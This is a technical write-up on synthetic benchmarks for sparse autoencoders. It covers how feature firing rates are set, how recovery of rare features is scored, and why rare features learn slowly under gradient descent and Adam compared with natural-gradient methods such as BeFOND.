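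If so, many features in the trees fire well below their specified rates. The rarest feature at the lowest level has a specified rate of about 0.0012 but an effective rate of about 0.00045. Plots of recovery against frequency on this benchmark should use firing rates counted in a large sample instead of the specified rates.

### Fixing L0 or the variance, clipping, and floors

The table lists the published settings. The firing rates for the generators of Song and colleagues and O'Neill and colleagues are calculated from their settings under the assumptions above, and those for SynthSAEBench are the configured values.

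| Generator | Planted features | Dimensions | True L0 | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, log-uniform | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.063 | 0.0000032 |
| Choi and colleagues, a = 0 | 12,288 | 768 | 60 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| Choi and colleagues, a = 1.0 | 12,288 | 768 | 51 | 1 | 0.00049 |
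| O'Neill and colleagues, a = 1.0 | 16 | 8 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.065 |
| Song and colleagues, ten clusters, a = 1.0 | 800 | 20 | 8 | 0.034 | 0.0034 |
| Song and colleagues, two-phase | 400,000 | 20 | 8 | 0.023 | 0.000000003 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.4 | 0.0005 |

Fixing L0 is the better default for comparing exponents. A larger exponent then only moves firings from the tail to the head, and an SAE with a preset number of active latents has the same target L0 at every exponent. Clipping undermines this by changing L0. Choi and colleagues try TopK SAEs with 60, 90 and 120 active latents, all above the true L0 of 51 at a = 1.0.

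Explained variance is measured relative to total variance. A squared error of 13.5 corresponds to an explained variance of 0.80 under the equal rates of Choi and colleagues, but 0.71 at a = 1.0. Multiplying all magnitudes by 1.22 would restore the total variance without changing the rates. This rescaling is worthwhile for designs with a sparsity penalty or a fixed threshold, because their behaviour depends on the scale of the activations. It does not make explained variance comparable between the two settings, because the error grows by the same factor as the variance.

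Even with L0 fixed, a larger exponent both gives the SAE fewer examples of the tail features and makes the head features more dominant. A control with equal firing rates can separate these effects using little compute. With 100,000 samples, each of the 12,288 features fires about 488 times, almost exactly as often as the rarest feature does in a million samples at a = 1.0. If the SAE learns features from 488 examples under equal rates but not in the Zipf tail, a shortage of distinct examples cannot be the whole explanation.

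An experimenter can handle rates above 1 in three ways. The first is to clip them to 1 and report the lower L0. The second is to clip them and solve for C again. In the example with 12,288 features and a = 1.0, this raises C to 7.16, restores the L0 of 60, and leaves seven features always on. The rarest feature then fires 583 times per million samples instead of 489. The third is to flatten the head with an offset, making the rate proportional to 1/(r + β). With β = 6.8, the value that Ayonrinde fitted to real latents, only the first feature's rate exceeds 1, by less than 0.04. L0 stays at 60 and the total variance is about 58.5. The third option is the most attractive because it removes nearly all the clipping and is closer to the measured head. Always-on features are justified only if the test is meant to include them, for example to see whether an SAE assigns latents to them.

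A minimum firing rate sets a minimum expected number of examples for each feature in a given number of samples. SynthSAEBench uses a minimum of 0.0005 and 200 million training samples, so even a feature at the minimum fires about 100,000 times. In the million samples of Choi and colleagues, a feature of nearly the same rarity fires 489 times, although they pass over those samples five times. The rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a feature is to learn, and the description of a test should also include expected firings.

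A floor removes the features an autoencoder is most likely to miss, and real models may well have features rarer than the floor allows. Imposing it by raising every lower rate to the minimum creates a group of equally rare features and increases L0, whereas the stretch in SynthSAEBench makes the tail fall faster towards the minimum. In studies of the rarest features, it seems better to omit the floor, increase the sample size, and report separately on features that fired too rarely to be learnable.

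### Keeping frequency independent of everything else

Choi and colleagues shuffle the ranks before they assign firing rates. This is mainly a precaution, because their feature directions and magnitudes are already random and independent of the feature's index. The shuffle is essential when anything else in the generator depends on the index, such as directions made in a particular order or magnitudes that change along the list.

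SynthSAEBench deliberately links a feature's frequency to its other properties. Mean magnitudes fall from 5.0 for the most frequent feature to 4.0 for the rarest, which reduces the rarest feature's contribution to the variance by about a third. The hierarchy creates a stronger link, because its trees fill up in order of frequency. The roots are the 128 most frequent features, and the 5,504 rarest features belong to no tree, so they are free of the gating and exclusivity that apply to more frequent ones. This arrangement may be a fair imitation of real concepts, since general ideas are more common than specific ones, but it means that recovery by frequency reflects position in the hierarchy as well as rarity. Shuffling does not fix this, because the compensation requires parents to be at least as frequent as their children. To measure the effect of firing rates alone, an experimenter has to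 switch off the hierarchy and give all features the same distribution of magnitudes.

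## Measuring recovery so that rare features count

The generator provides the planted features as ground truth, but experimenters score an SAE against them in different ways. Two scores for the same SAE can differ widely, especially on rare features. Much of the difference comes from whether a score averages over samples, latents or planted features.

### Explained variance barely depends on the tail

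Explained variance compares the squared reconstruction error with the total variance of the activations:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖².

Explained variance equals 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than predicting the mean. Because it averages over samples, a planted feature counts in proportion to the variance it contributes. If features are independent and have equal magnitudes, that variance is nearly proportional to the feature's firing rate.

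The log-uniform rates of Korznikov and colleagues, from 10^(−5.5) to 10^(−1.2), show how uneven the weighting becomes. The limits are 4.3 powers of ten apart, so the commonest fraction q of the features produces

(1 − 10^(−4.3q)) / (1 − 10^(−4.3))

of all firings. The commonest 8% produce 55% of firings, the commonest 43% produce 99%, and the rarer half produce 0.7%. An SAE could ignore the rarer half entirely and lose less than 0.01 of explained variance.

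With these rates, Korznikov and colleagues measured the same explained variance, 0.71, for an SAE that recovered 43% of the features and for others that recovered 7–9%. Perfectly reconstructing only the most common 43% of features would give about 0.99, so missing rare features account for almost none of the better SAE's error, most of which must come from common features. The other SAEs reached 0.71 even though the features they recovered account for at most 59% of firings, so some of their latents must reproduce variance without pointing along any planted direction.

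### Matching latents to planted directions

A direct test of recovery compares directions. The simplest version gives each planted feature the cosine similarity of its nearest latent:

best match(fᵢ) = maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ),

where dⱼ is the direction of latent j. Korznikov and colleagues count a feature as recovered if this value exceeds 0.8. The threshold varies between papers: *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses 0.7 to compare dictionaries from different training runs.

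The choice of threshold matters when one latent lies between two features. If the two planted directions are perpendicular and the latent lies halfway between them, its cosine with each is 0.707. It therefore counts as recovering both features at a threshold of 0.7 and neither at 0.8. Even 0.8 is not strict enough in a space of few dimensions, because a halfway latent still counts for both features if the cosine between them exceeds 0.28. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each has about seven neighbours that close.

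One-to-one matching prevents this double credit. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each latent with at most one planted feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine. Direction recovery is the mean cosine of these pairs. Suppose latent A has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with features 1 and 2, while latent B has a cosine of 0.1 with both. The best-match average is 0.7, because latent A is the best match for both features. One-to-one matching pairs A with feature 1 and B with feature 2, which lowers the average to 0.45.

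The two methods can agree closely. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied both to SAEs trained from different random seeds and found that the best-match average was only slightly higher. The latents that scored higher under best matching did so by sharing a partner already assigned to another latent. The gap may well be larger in a synthetic test with a long tail, because many rare features can lack a latent of their own.

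Signed cosines are the safer choice when feature magnitudes are positive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the cosine's absolute value, so a latent that points directly away from a planted feature counts as a perfect match. But a latent with non-negative activations cannot reproduce a positive feature if it points the opposite way.

Direction scores do not measure whether a latent fires at the right time. As a control, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shuffles a trained SAE's directions among its latents. The set of directions stays the same, so direction recovery cannot change, but the latents now fire for the wrong directions.

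### Two scores called MCC

Coefficient recovery does depend on firing. For each matched pair it takes the correlation, over evaluation samples, between the planted activation aᵢ = bᵢcᵢ and the latent's activation:

coefficient recovery = mean over i of corr(aᵢ, z_π(i)),

where π(i) is the latent matched to feature i. A correlation ignores overall scale, so a latent whose activations are all too small by the same factor loses nothing.

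Choi and colleagues use MCC (mean coefficient correlation) for coefficient recovery and DCS for direction recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use MCC for direction recovery, as do Song and colleagues. The two quantities can differ widely. In one failed run by Choi and colleagues, direction recovery was 0.18 and coefficient recovery was 0.02. MCC values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

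Both definitions depend on how the experimenter pairs latents with features. Choi and colleagues pair them by direction. To test this choice, they compared SAEs trained from different seeds on an image model and also paired the latents by how strongly each one fired on each of 50,000 images. The ranking of the seven methods stayed the same on two of the three scores. On the third, the mean cosine between matched directions, two methods with similar values swapped places.

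Seed-to-seed comparisons like this one don't require knowing the true features, so they can be used on real models. In the synthetic experiments of Choi and colleagues, agreement between seeds correlated with true recovery at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for coefficients. These results are encouraging, but the correlations are between averages, and SAEs that all miss the same rare features could still agree about the common ones.

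### Why rare firings are hard to detect

A latent can also be scored as a detector of its planted feature. Recall is the share of the feature's firings on which the latent fires, precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is really active, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A latent's precision depends strongly on how often its feature fires. Suppose two latents are equally good by the usual standards, each firing on 95% of the samples that contain its feature and on 0.1% of those that don't. One tracks a feature that fires on 5% of samples, and the other tracks a feature that fires on 0.05%.

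| Per million samples | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Firings of the feature | 50,000 | 500 |
| Correct firings of the latent | 47,500 | 475 |
| False alarms | 950 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Correlation of the on–off patterns | 0.96 | 0.55 |

About two thirds of the second latent's firings are false alarms. In general, with recall r, firing rate p and false-alarm rate e,

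precision = r p / (r p + e (1 − p)).

To reach a precision of 0.98, the rare feature's latent would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001%, a hundred times lower. Superposition makes that difficult because interference from other features is no weaker when a feature is rare. Raising the firing threshold would remove false alarms but also weak correct firings.

Accuracy, the share of samples on which a latent is right about whether a feature is present, is nearly useless for rare features. If a feature is present in 0.05% of samples, a latent that never fires is right 99.95% of the time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained supervised classifiers on the 4,096 most frequent features of their benchmark and measured a mean accuracy of 0.9998 but a mean F1 of 0.974.

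Balancing the test data does not solve the problem, because it hides the rare feature's difficulty. With equal numbers of samples with and without the feature, both latents in the example have an accuracy of about 0.97. In Chanin's audit, classifiers that each used 16 latents scored above 0.99 on balanced data for almost every trained SAE, while those SAEs' direction recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

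F1 is also sensitive to latents that fire too often, while direction recovery is not. As Chanin raised L0 from 15 to 45, F1 fell steadily in four of the five SAE designs and peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30 in the fifth, while direction recovery stayed level or rose gently. Tuning L0 on direction recovery alone may therefore lead to an SAE with many false alarms, which lower precision most for rare features.

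### Which features the average includes

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute direction recovery as

(1 / min(w, m)) Σ |cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)|,

where the sum runs over the matched pairs. They recommend a width w of 4,096 for a benchmark with m = 16,384 planted features. One-to-one matching then leaves 12,288 features without a partner, and these do not enter the average.

Chanin's audit includes an artificial SAE whose dictionary consists of the 4,096 most frequent planted directions and whose activations are exactly right. By construction, it scores 1.0 on both direction recovery and F1, although it lacks three quarters of the planted features. If direction recovery were instead averaged over all m planted features, with zero for each unmatched one, it would be 0.25.

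Dividing by the smaller number is reasonable for comparing designs at one width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that SAEs for language models are always narrower than the unknown number of true features, and they want designs that learn clean features despite this. But measuring how much of the tail an SAE covers, or comparing SAEs of different widths, requires dividing by all m features.

Their F1 has a related limitation because it averages over latents. They compare each latent with the planted feature nearest to it in direction, so a feature that is nearest to no latent has no influence on the score, while a feature with five latents counts five times. A further score, uniqueness, partly compensates for this:

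uniqueness = number of different planted features that are some latent's nearest match / w.

Low uniqueness means many latents share the same nearest features, but high uniqueness is less informative because even a meaningless latent has a nearest feature. Random latents have an expected uniqueness of about 0.88 with 4,096 latents and 16,384 planted features, and about 0.63 with equal numbers of latents and features.

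Chanin labels the 4,096 most frequent features "in-sae" and the other 12,288 "out-of-sae", on the assumption that an SAE of width 4,096 learns roughly the most frequent ones. The out-of-sae group serves as a negative control. If an indirect quality score is high for features the SAE does not track, the score is suspect.

The split is a crude measure of recovery. It assigns features by rank without checking which ones the SAE learned, and an SAE may carry traces of a feature that has no latent. On the standard benchmark, the classifiers' accuracy on single out-of-sae features had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with direction recovery. When Chanin multiplied all firing rates by 1.5, the correlation rose to 0.73. Chanin explains that in-sae latents correlated with a missing feature can stand in for it once that feature fires often enough.

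Rare F1 addresses the tail more directly by matching latents and features one to one and averaging F1 over the rarest quarter of the features. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) use it in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, where they train SAEs on the same benchmark with 16,384 latents, enough for every planted feature to have its own. Two of these SAEs both had a direction recovery of 0.81, but their Rare F1 scores were 0.82 and 0.59.

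Rare F1 has two weaknesses. First, on this benchmark it confounds rarity with hierarchy, because none of the rarest quarter of features belongs to a tree. Second, the cut-off is relative, so equal scores on two generators can describe features of very different rarity. Features in the rarest quarter of SynthSAEBench very probably each fire between 500 and 1,000 times per million samples, while those in the rarest quarter under the log-uniform rates of Korznikov and colleagues each fire fewer than 38 times.

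### The score of a random dictionary

An unlearned feature does not have a direction recovery of zero. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768. But matching picks the best of many candidates, and the largest of n such cosines is roughly

√(2 ln n / d).

For 16,384 candidates in 768 dimensions, this gives 0.16. The formula slightly overestimates the value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured an average of about 0.15 in their benchmark for the absolute cosine between a planted direction and its closest neighbour. In several of the worst runs by Choi and colleagues, also in 768 dimensions, direction recovery was 0.16 to 0.18 and coefficient recovery was 0.02 to 0.03. Those SAEs had learned almost nothing, even though a direction recovery of 0.18 might look like partial success.

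Chance matters more in small spaces. With 3,200 candidates in 100 dimensions, a random dictionary has an average best match of about 0.35. An SAE that learned the commonest 8% of the features perfectly and nothing else would average only about 0.40. The correction

(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

sets a random dictionary to 0 and a perfect one to 1. It would turn this 0.40 back into 0.08. The safest estimate of chance comes from scoring a random dictionary of the same width with the same code, because it also accounts for one-to-one matching and the treatment of signs.

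Even after the correction, an average score is ambiguous, because a score of 0.5 could mean that the SAE learned half the features perfectly or all of them imprecisely. The share of features above a cosine of 0.8 distinguishes these cases, and its chance level in 768 dimensions is effectively zero. F1 also has a negligible chance level for rare features, because a latent that fires at random at its feature's rate p has an expected F1 of about p.

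### How many evaluation samples a rare feature needs

If a feature fires K times in the evaluation data, the standard error of its estimated recall is

√(r(1 − r)/K).

For a true recall of 0.95, the standard error of measured recall is 0.07 with 10 firings and 0.02 with 100. One hundred firings is therefore a sensible minimum for judging a single feature. A feature that fires at rate p needs about 100/p samples to reach that minimum, which is 2,000 samples at a rate of 5%, 200,000 at 0.05%, and 32 million for the rarest features used by Korznikov and colleagues.

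Estimating precision takes at least as many samples as estimating recall. If false alarms are about as frequent as correct firings, observing 100 false alarms also takes roughly 100/p samples. Generating extra samples in which the rare feature is always on would improve the estimate of recall but would not help measure false alarms.

Estimating the average recall over a band of features takes fewer firings per feature than estimating each feature's recall separately. If 300 features fire ten times each, the band has 3,000 firings, enough to estimate its mean recall well even though the individual estimates are poor. Recall and correlation are undefined for features that never fire in the evaluation data. Dropping these features removes the hardest cases from the average, while scoring them as zero counts a lack of data as a failure of the SAE.

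Scores that require two features to fire together need far more samples. Getting 100 joint firings from two independent features with rates p₁ and p₂ takes 100/(p₁p₂) samples, which is 400 million when both rates are 0.05%. In Chanin's tests with 60,000 samples, pairs of out-of-sae features never reached 100 joint firings, even when each side of the pair combined two features.

Synthetic data make large evaluation sets practical for measuring the recovery of single features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's generator produces hundreds of thousands of samples per second on one graphics processor, so drawing 32 million takes a few minutes at most.

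### Reporting recovery by frequency band

The best published example of how to report recovery is a plot by Vafaii and colleagues, who divide the planted features into fifths by frequency. For each fifth, they give the mean F1 and the share of features matched with a cosine similarity above 0.8. They measure the frequencies on 500,000 samples and F1 on a million held-out ones. Fixed frequency bands would be better than fifths, because a band from 0.01% to 0.1% covers the same frequencies in every generator.

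The table applies such bands to the 3,200 log-uniform features of Korznikov and colleagues, with expected numbers of features.

| Firing rate | Planted features | Share of all firings | Samples for 100 firings of the rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%–6.3% | 595 | 84% | 10,000 |
| 0.1%–1% | 744 | 14% | 100,000 |
| 0.01%–0.1% | 744 | 1.4% | 1 million |
| 0.001%–0.01% | 744 | 0.14% | 10 million |
| 0.0003%–0.001% | 372 | 0.01% | 32 million |

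For each band, a report should then give:

- the share of all its planted features, matched or not, with a one-to-one cosine above 0.8
- the mean matched cosine, next to the value for a random dictionary of the same width
- mean precision and recall as well as F1, since a low F1 alone does not reveal whether the latents miss firings or add false ones
- the range of firings per feature in the training data and in the evaluation data
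- the number of features with fewer than 100 evaluation firings, and how the averages treat those that never fired.

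## Why rare features are learned slowly, and what speeds them up

An SAE can miss a rare planted feature because the training data contain too few examples of it, because each training step corrects its latent only slightly, or because missing it barely raises the loss. All three effects grow as the firing rate falls, so a plot of recovery against frequency cannot show which one is responsible. Extra samples fix a shortage of examples, and a different optimiser can make the corrections larger, but neither helps if the dictionary with the lowest loss leaves the feature out.

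### Examples, corrections and loss

How many examples a feature needs depends on what else is active, because every firing comes mixed with other features. In the steepest Zipf setting of Choi and colleagues, the rarest feature fires in 489 of every million samples. If we knew exactly which ones, averaging those 489 samples and subtracting the overall mean would cancel most of the interference and give a direction with a cosine of about 0.96 with the planted one. The rarest log-uniform feature of Korznikov and colleagues fires about three times per million samples, with magnitudes near 1, and the same calculation gives 0.36, hardly better than the 0.35 of a random dictionary. At a million samples, having too few examples could explain why an SAE misses the log-uniform feature, but less easily why it misses the Zipf one. The SAE's task is harder than this averaging, though, because it must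 also discover when the feature fires.

Each training step follows the average gradient over a batch. Only samples on which a latent fires correct its direction, so the average correction is proportional to its firing rate p. Longer training makes up for small corrections, even if it only repeats the same samples, but repetition adds no new examples.

Leaving the feature out raises the mean squared error by about p E[c²], its rate times its mean squared magnitude. For the rarest feature in the same Zipf setting, this is 0.00055, against a total variance of 45.8. Under an L1 penalty with weight λ, a latent dedicated to an isolated feature lowers the loss by (c − λ/2)² on each firing if c exceeds λ/2, and by p times that on average. This average reduction shrinks as the feature gets rarer but stays positive. Rarity makes a feature not worth representing only when latents are scarce, because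 a latent then lowers the loss more by representing a more common one.

Peng and colleagues prove a guarantee for dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. If the distribution is regular, a sufficiently good dictionary of width w must recover any feature whose firing rate is more than a constant multiple of the combined rate of all features rarer than the w-th most common. For Zipf rates with an exponent a above 1, the number of features covered grows as w^(1−1/a). With 10,000 latents and a = 1.3, this is 8.4, so ignoring the constant, the guarantee covers only a handful of the most common features. The guarantee is a lower limit and doesn't establish whether the dictionary also recovers rarer features.

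*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) approximates the loss by a sum over features, weighting each by the probability that it fires alone times its mean squared magnitude. The approximation requires every feature's firing rate to be at most 1/m, which limits L0 to 1, and even at that limit the error bound is as large as the largest possible loss. With equal rates and an L0 of 20, a feature fires alone on only about one in 500 million of its firings. For such generators, the firing rate times the mean squared magnitude, p E[c²], is the better estimate of how much a missing feature adds to the loss.

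### How the firing rate enters the gradient

The slow correction is easiest to see with one feature. Let f be its direction, and suppose a latent fires with activation 1 exactly when the feature does, but still has the wrong direction d. If the rest of the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is half the squared error, then

average loss = (p/2) ‖d − f‖²

gradient = p (d − f).

In the limit of small steps, called gradient flow, a learning rate η gives

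‖d(t) − f‖ = ‖d(0) − f‖ e^(−ηpt).

The error halves every ln 2/(ηp) units of time. With η = 1, the halving time is 1.7 units for the most frequent feature in SynthSAEBench (p = 0.4) and 1,386 units for the rarest (p = 0.0005).

Theorem 4.2 of Vafaii and colleagues extends this to a whole dictionary. Its latents are either on or off, with probabilities that the method infers for each sample. The argument has five steps:

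1. Fix a batch of samples and the inferred latent activations z. Let M be the average of z zᵀ over the batch. Its diagonal entries are the latents' firing rates, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, and its other entries are the rates at which pairs fire together.
2. The average loss is then quadratic in the decoder D. If M is invertible, the loss has a single minimum at D* = ⟨x zᵀ⟩ M⁻¹, where the angle brackets denote the average over the batch.
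3. The gradient is (D − D*) M.
4. Under gradient flow, the error D − D* therefore changes at the rate −η (D − D*) M, and along each eigenvector of M it decays exponentially, at a speed of η times the eigenvalue.
5. The largest eigenvalue of M is at least its largest diagonal entry, and the smallest is at most its smallest diagonal entry. The slowest direction therefore takes at least p_max/p_min times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction.

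The actual ratio can be larger than this bound. If m independent features all have rate p, the bound is 1, but the eigenvalue ratio is 1 + L0/(1 − p), or about 21 for the equal-rate generator of Korznikov and colleagues. Learning is then fast in the one direction where all latents move together and equally slow in all the others, so no feature is at a disadvantage.

### The square root under Adam

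Many SAE baselines use the optimiser Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Vafaii and colleagues analyse a simplified case with known activations, independent features and Gaussian noise. They freeze Adam's running average at the value expected when the decoder is correct.

At that point the gradient is pure noise and is non-zero only on samples where the latent fires, so its mean square over a batch of B samples is proportional to p/B. Adam divides the correction, which is proportional to p, by the square root of this mean square, so the learning speed is proportional to √p. The slowest direction then takes at least √(p_max/p_min) times as long as the fastest. For Zipf rates, this halves the exponent in the bound. The small constant that Adam adds to avoid division by zero can only widen the gap.

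| Generator | Highest rate | Lowest rate | Minimum slowdown, gradient flow | Minimum slowdown, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 1 | 1 |
| Choi and colleagues, a = 0.5, 12,288 features | 0.272 | 0.0025 | 111 | 11 |
| SynthSAEBench | 0.4 | 0.0005 | 800 | 28 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, log-uniform | 0.063 | 0.0000032 | 20,000 | 141 |

The bound should come from a generator's actual rates, not its stated exponent. For SynthSAEBench, the stated exponent would give a ratio of 128 instead of 800. The bound also depends on activation magnitudes, because when activations are not limited to 0 and 1, the diagonal of M contains p E[c²] in place of p. Rarer features in SynthSAEBench are also weaker, which raises the ratio from 800 to about 1,250 and its square root to 35.

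*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in language models. Under gradient descent, the loss on infrequent words fell more slowly than the loss on frequent ones. Adam and methods that use only the sign of the gradient were less sensitive to frequency. The paper also proves that, in continuous time, sign descent does not converge slowly on rare classes. This is compatible with the square-root bound, which applies when gradient noise dominates, as it usually does for a feature that fires once per batch or less. When batches are large enough to make the gradient nearly noiseless, Adam's divisor is proportional to p, so p cancels out of the update.

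In language data, slow learning of infrequent words is visible in the average loss, because most samples come from such words. In a synthetic SAE test, rare features contribute so little to the average loss that the loss curve can look flat while they are still far from learned.

### Where real training departs from the theorem

The most important assumption is that the latent activations stay fixed. D* is the best decoder for the current activations, not the planted dictionary. Early in training, no latent tracks a given rare feature, and the theorem's exponential decay isn't useful for describing how that feature is learned until a latent starts firing for it. If the activations are wrong, the decoder converges to the wrong target, and a better optimiser only speeds up that convergence. The theorem also leaves out the encoder of an ordinary SAE, which has to learn when each latent should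 fire.

A second difficulty is that a batch may contain no examples of a rare feature. In a batch of 2,048 samples, a feature with a rate of 0.0005 fires about once on average, and in 36% of batches it does not fire at all. The rarest log-uniform feature appears in about one batch in 150. In a TopK SAE, some latent is routinely off for every sample in a batch, which makes M non-invertible. The theorem avoids this because its latents always have some probability of being on.

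Because of these gaps, 800 and 28 are poor predictions of training time. But they do reflect a real handicap, which remains even after a latent has found its feature. Larger batches do not remove it under plain gradient descent.

### Dividing out the rate

Ordinary gradient descent measures the size of a step by how far the parameters move, while the natural gradient measures it by how much the model's predicted distribution changes. Turning a rare latent's direction changes few predictions, so the natural gradient gives that latent a proportionally larger step. In the one-feature example, it divides p (d − f) by p, leaving d − f.

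For a whole decoder, the natural gradient multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of M_p, the matrix of firing and joint firing rates under the model's prior (its expectation before it uses the sample). If M_p equals M, this inverse cancels the M in the ordinary gradient, and every decoder error shrinks by the same factor e^(−ηt), whatever the firing rates. If the matrices agree only to within a fraction ε, Vafaii and colleagues show that a weighted total of the errors still shrinks at no less than 1 − ε times the full speed. Matching only the firing rates is not enough, because M also contains the joint firing rates.

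Their method, BeFOND, combines this learning rule with a way of inferring activations that doesn't use an encoder. Each latent starts with a prior probability of being on, and the method then revises all the probabilities one or more times. Latents with overlapping directions suppress each other, so evidence already accounted for by one latent counts less for another, which is called explaining away. BeFOND takes M_p from the probabilities before the latest revision, so M_p and M should agree better as inference settles. The main synthetic run used between one and ten revisions per batch, chosen uniformly at random. About a tenth of batches therefore had a single revision, and for these M_p came from the initial prior and probably matched M less well.

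A rare feature learned as quickly as a common one can still be learned less accurately. At BeFOND's initial learning rate of 0.02, a latent's direction is in effect an average over roughly the last 50 batches. Those batches contain about 50 firings of a feature with a firing rate of 0.0005, compared with about 41,000 for a feature with a rate of 0.4. As the learning rate falls, the average covers more batches and becomes less noisy, but the rare feature still has fewer examples.

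### The test with one latent per feature

Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, one for each planted feature, so a shortage of latents could not explain why a method missed a feature. Each method trained on roughly 200 million samples, which gave even the rarest features plenty of examples. The table shows means over three training runs, except for the modified versions, which had one run each. The modifications include measures against inactive latents, a falling learning rate and a retuned L0. Rare F1 is the mean F1 over the rarest quarter of the features.

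| Method | Direction recovery | Rare F1 | L0 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 0.187 | 45.0 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.298 | 34.9 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.583 | 0.405 | 20.0 | 5,159 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.651 | 0.524 | 35.0 | 149 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.784 | 0.726 | 53.8 | 570 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.813 | 0.824 | 29.7 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.952 | 35.7 | 0.3 |
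| BatchTopK, modified | 0.812 | 0.585 | 45.0 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.861 | 0.729 | 40.0 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.841 | 0.846 | 35.0 | 495 |

BeFOND has the best recovery and the best Rare F1 by a clear margin. It is harder to say how much of that comes from natural-gradient learning. The mean-field method is the closest comparison, because it also infers activations over repeated steps but trains its decoder with Adam. Its Rare F1 is 0.23 lower, as expected if Adam learns rare features more slowly, but its L0 is also much higher, which can lower F1.

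Other methods in the table do well on rare features without the natural gradient. Matching pursuit reaches a Rare F1 of 0.824, above its mean F1 of 0.783 over all features. Modified Matryoshka also scores slightly better on the rarest quarter than overall. Rarity was apparently not the main obstacle for these two at 200 million samples. This may be partly because the rarest quarter of the features lies outside the benchmark's hierarchy. JumpReLU originally left about half its latents dead, so it could recover at most about half the features. The modified version raised its Rare F1 from 0.187 to 0.729.

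A comparison of three versions of BeFOND provides better evidence for slow gradients. The version with natural gradients for both inference and learning reached a direction recovery of 0.500 and a Rare F1 of 0.280 after 1,000 updates. The other two used ordinary gradients for learning, although one kept natural gradients for inference, and both scored lower even after 100,000 updates. The rarest feature fires about 1,000 times in 1,000 batches of 2,048, so these two versions had received about 100,000 examples of it, and a shortage of examples cannot explain their lower scores.

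However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rule. Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately, so the two with natural inference also differ in learning rate, decoder norm and the limit on prior activity. No version pairs ordinary inference with natural learning. The ordinary versions also use the plain gradient rather than Adam, which raises the theoretical handicap from 28 to 800.

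With fixed activations and matching moments, 1,000 updates at the fast version's peak learning rate of 0.006 would shrink every decoder error about 400-fold. Direction recovery was still only 0.500, so most of the remaining difficulty must have come from the activations, which the theorem holds fixed. In another test, with 4,096 latents in 256 dimensions, the same learning settings gave a direction recovery of 0.281 when latents did not interact and 0.686 when overlapping latents suppressed each other. Inference therefore contributes a large part of BeFOND's advantage when directions overlap strongly.

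### Cost, and results on a language model

BeFOND takes about 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same number of samples. In Vafaii and colleagues' timings on eight graphics processors with 16,384 latents, BeFOND took 33 seconds on about a million language-model activations, while BatchTopK took 2.7 seconds. The mean-field method also took 2.7 seconds, despite its 20 inference steps, so repeated inference is probably not the main reason BeFOND is slow, although the mean-field method ran on different software. The decoder update is a more likely reason, because it has to solve linear systems involving M_p.

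The synthetic comparison trains each method on the same number of samples, not for the same computing time. If the same ratio of computing times holds on synthetic data, BatchTopK could process about 2.5 billion samples in the time BeFOND needs for 200 million. Matching samples is reasonable for real activations, which take a lot of computation to collect and a lot of space to store. A generator produces new samples with very little computation, so a comparison at equal computing time would be at least as informative.

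BeFOND's advantage on Gemma-2-2B activations depended on the test. With 524,288 latents and 50 million training tokens, it scored 0.827 on RAVEL, which measures whether an intervention changes one attribute and leaves others alone, against 0.748 for BatchTopK. Its accuracy at detecting concepts from a single latent was 0.789, against 0.774 for Matryoshka, and with five latents the methods scored nearly the same. After about 6 million tokens, BeFOND matched the single-latent accuracy of a Gemma Scope SAE trained on 8 billion. The model's true features are unknown, so these results cannot show whether better learning of rare features produced the gains.

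### Partial remedies

Natural-gradient learning can also be used in an SAE that keeps its encoder. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) applies a similar correction to the decoder of a TopK SAE. It divides the update by the matrix M, measured on the SAE's activations, after adding a small constant called damping to the diagonal for stability. Damping limits how much the correction speeds up rare features. With damping δ, an isolated feature with rate p learns at a speed proportional to p/(p + δ). At δ = 0.001, a feature with a rate of 0.0005 learns at a third of full speed. A feature with a rate of 0.4 then learns about 3 times as fast as the rare one, compared with 800 times as fast without the correction.

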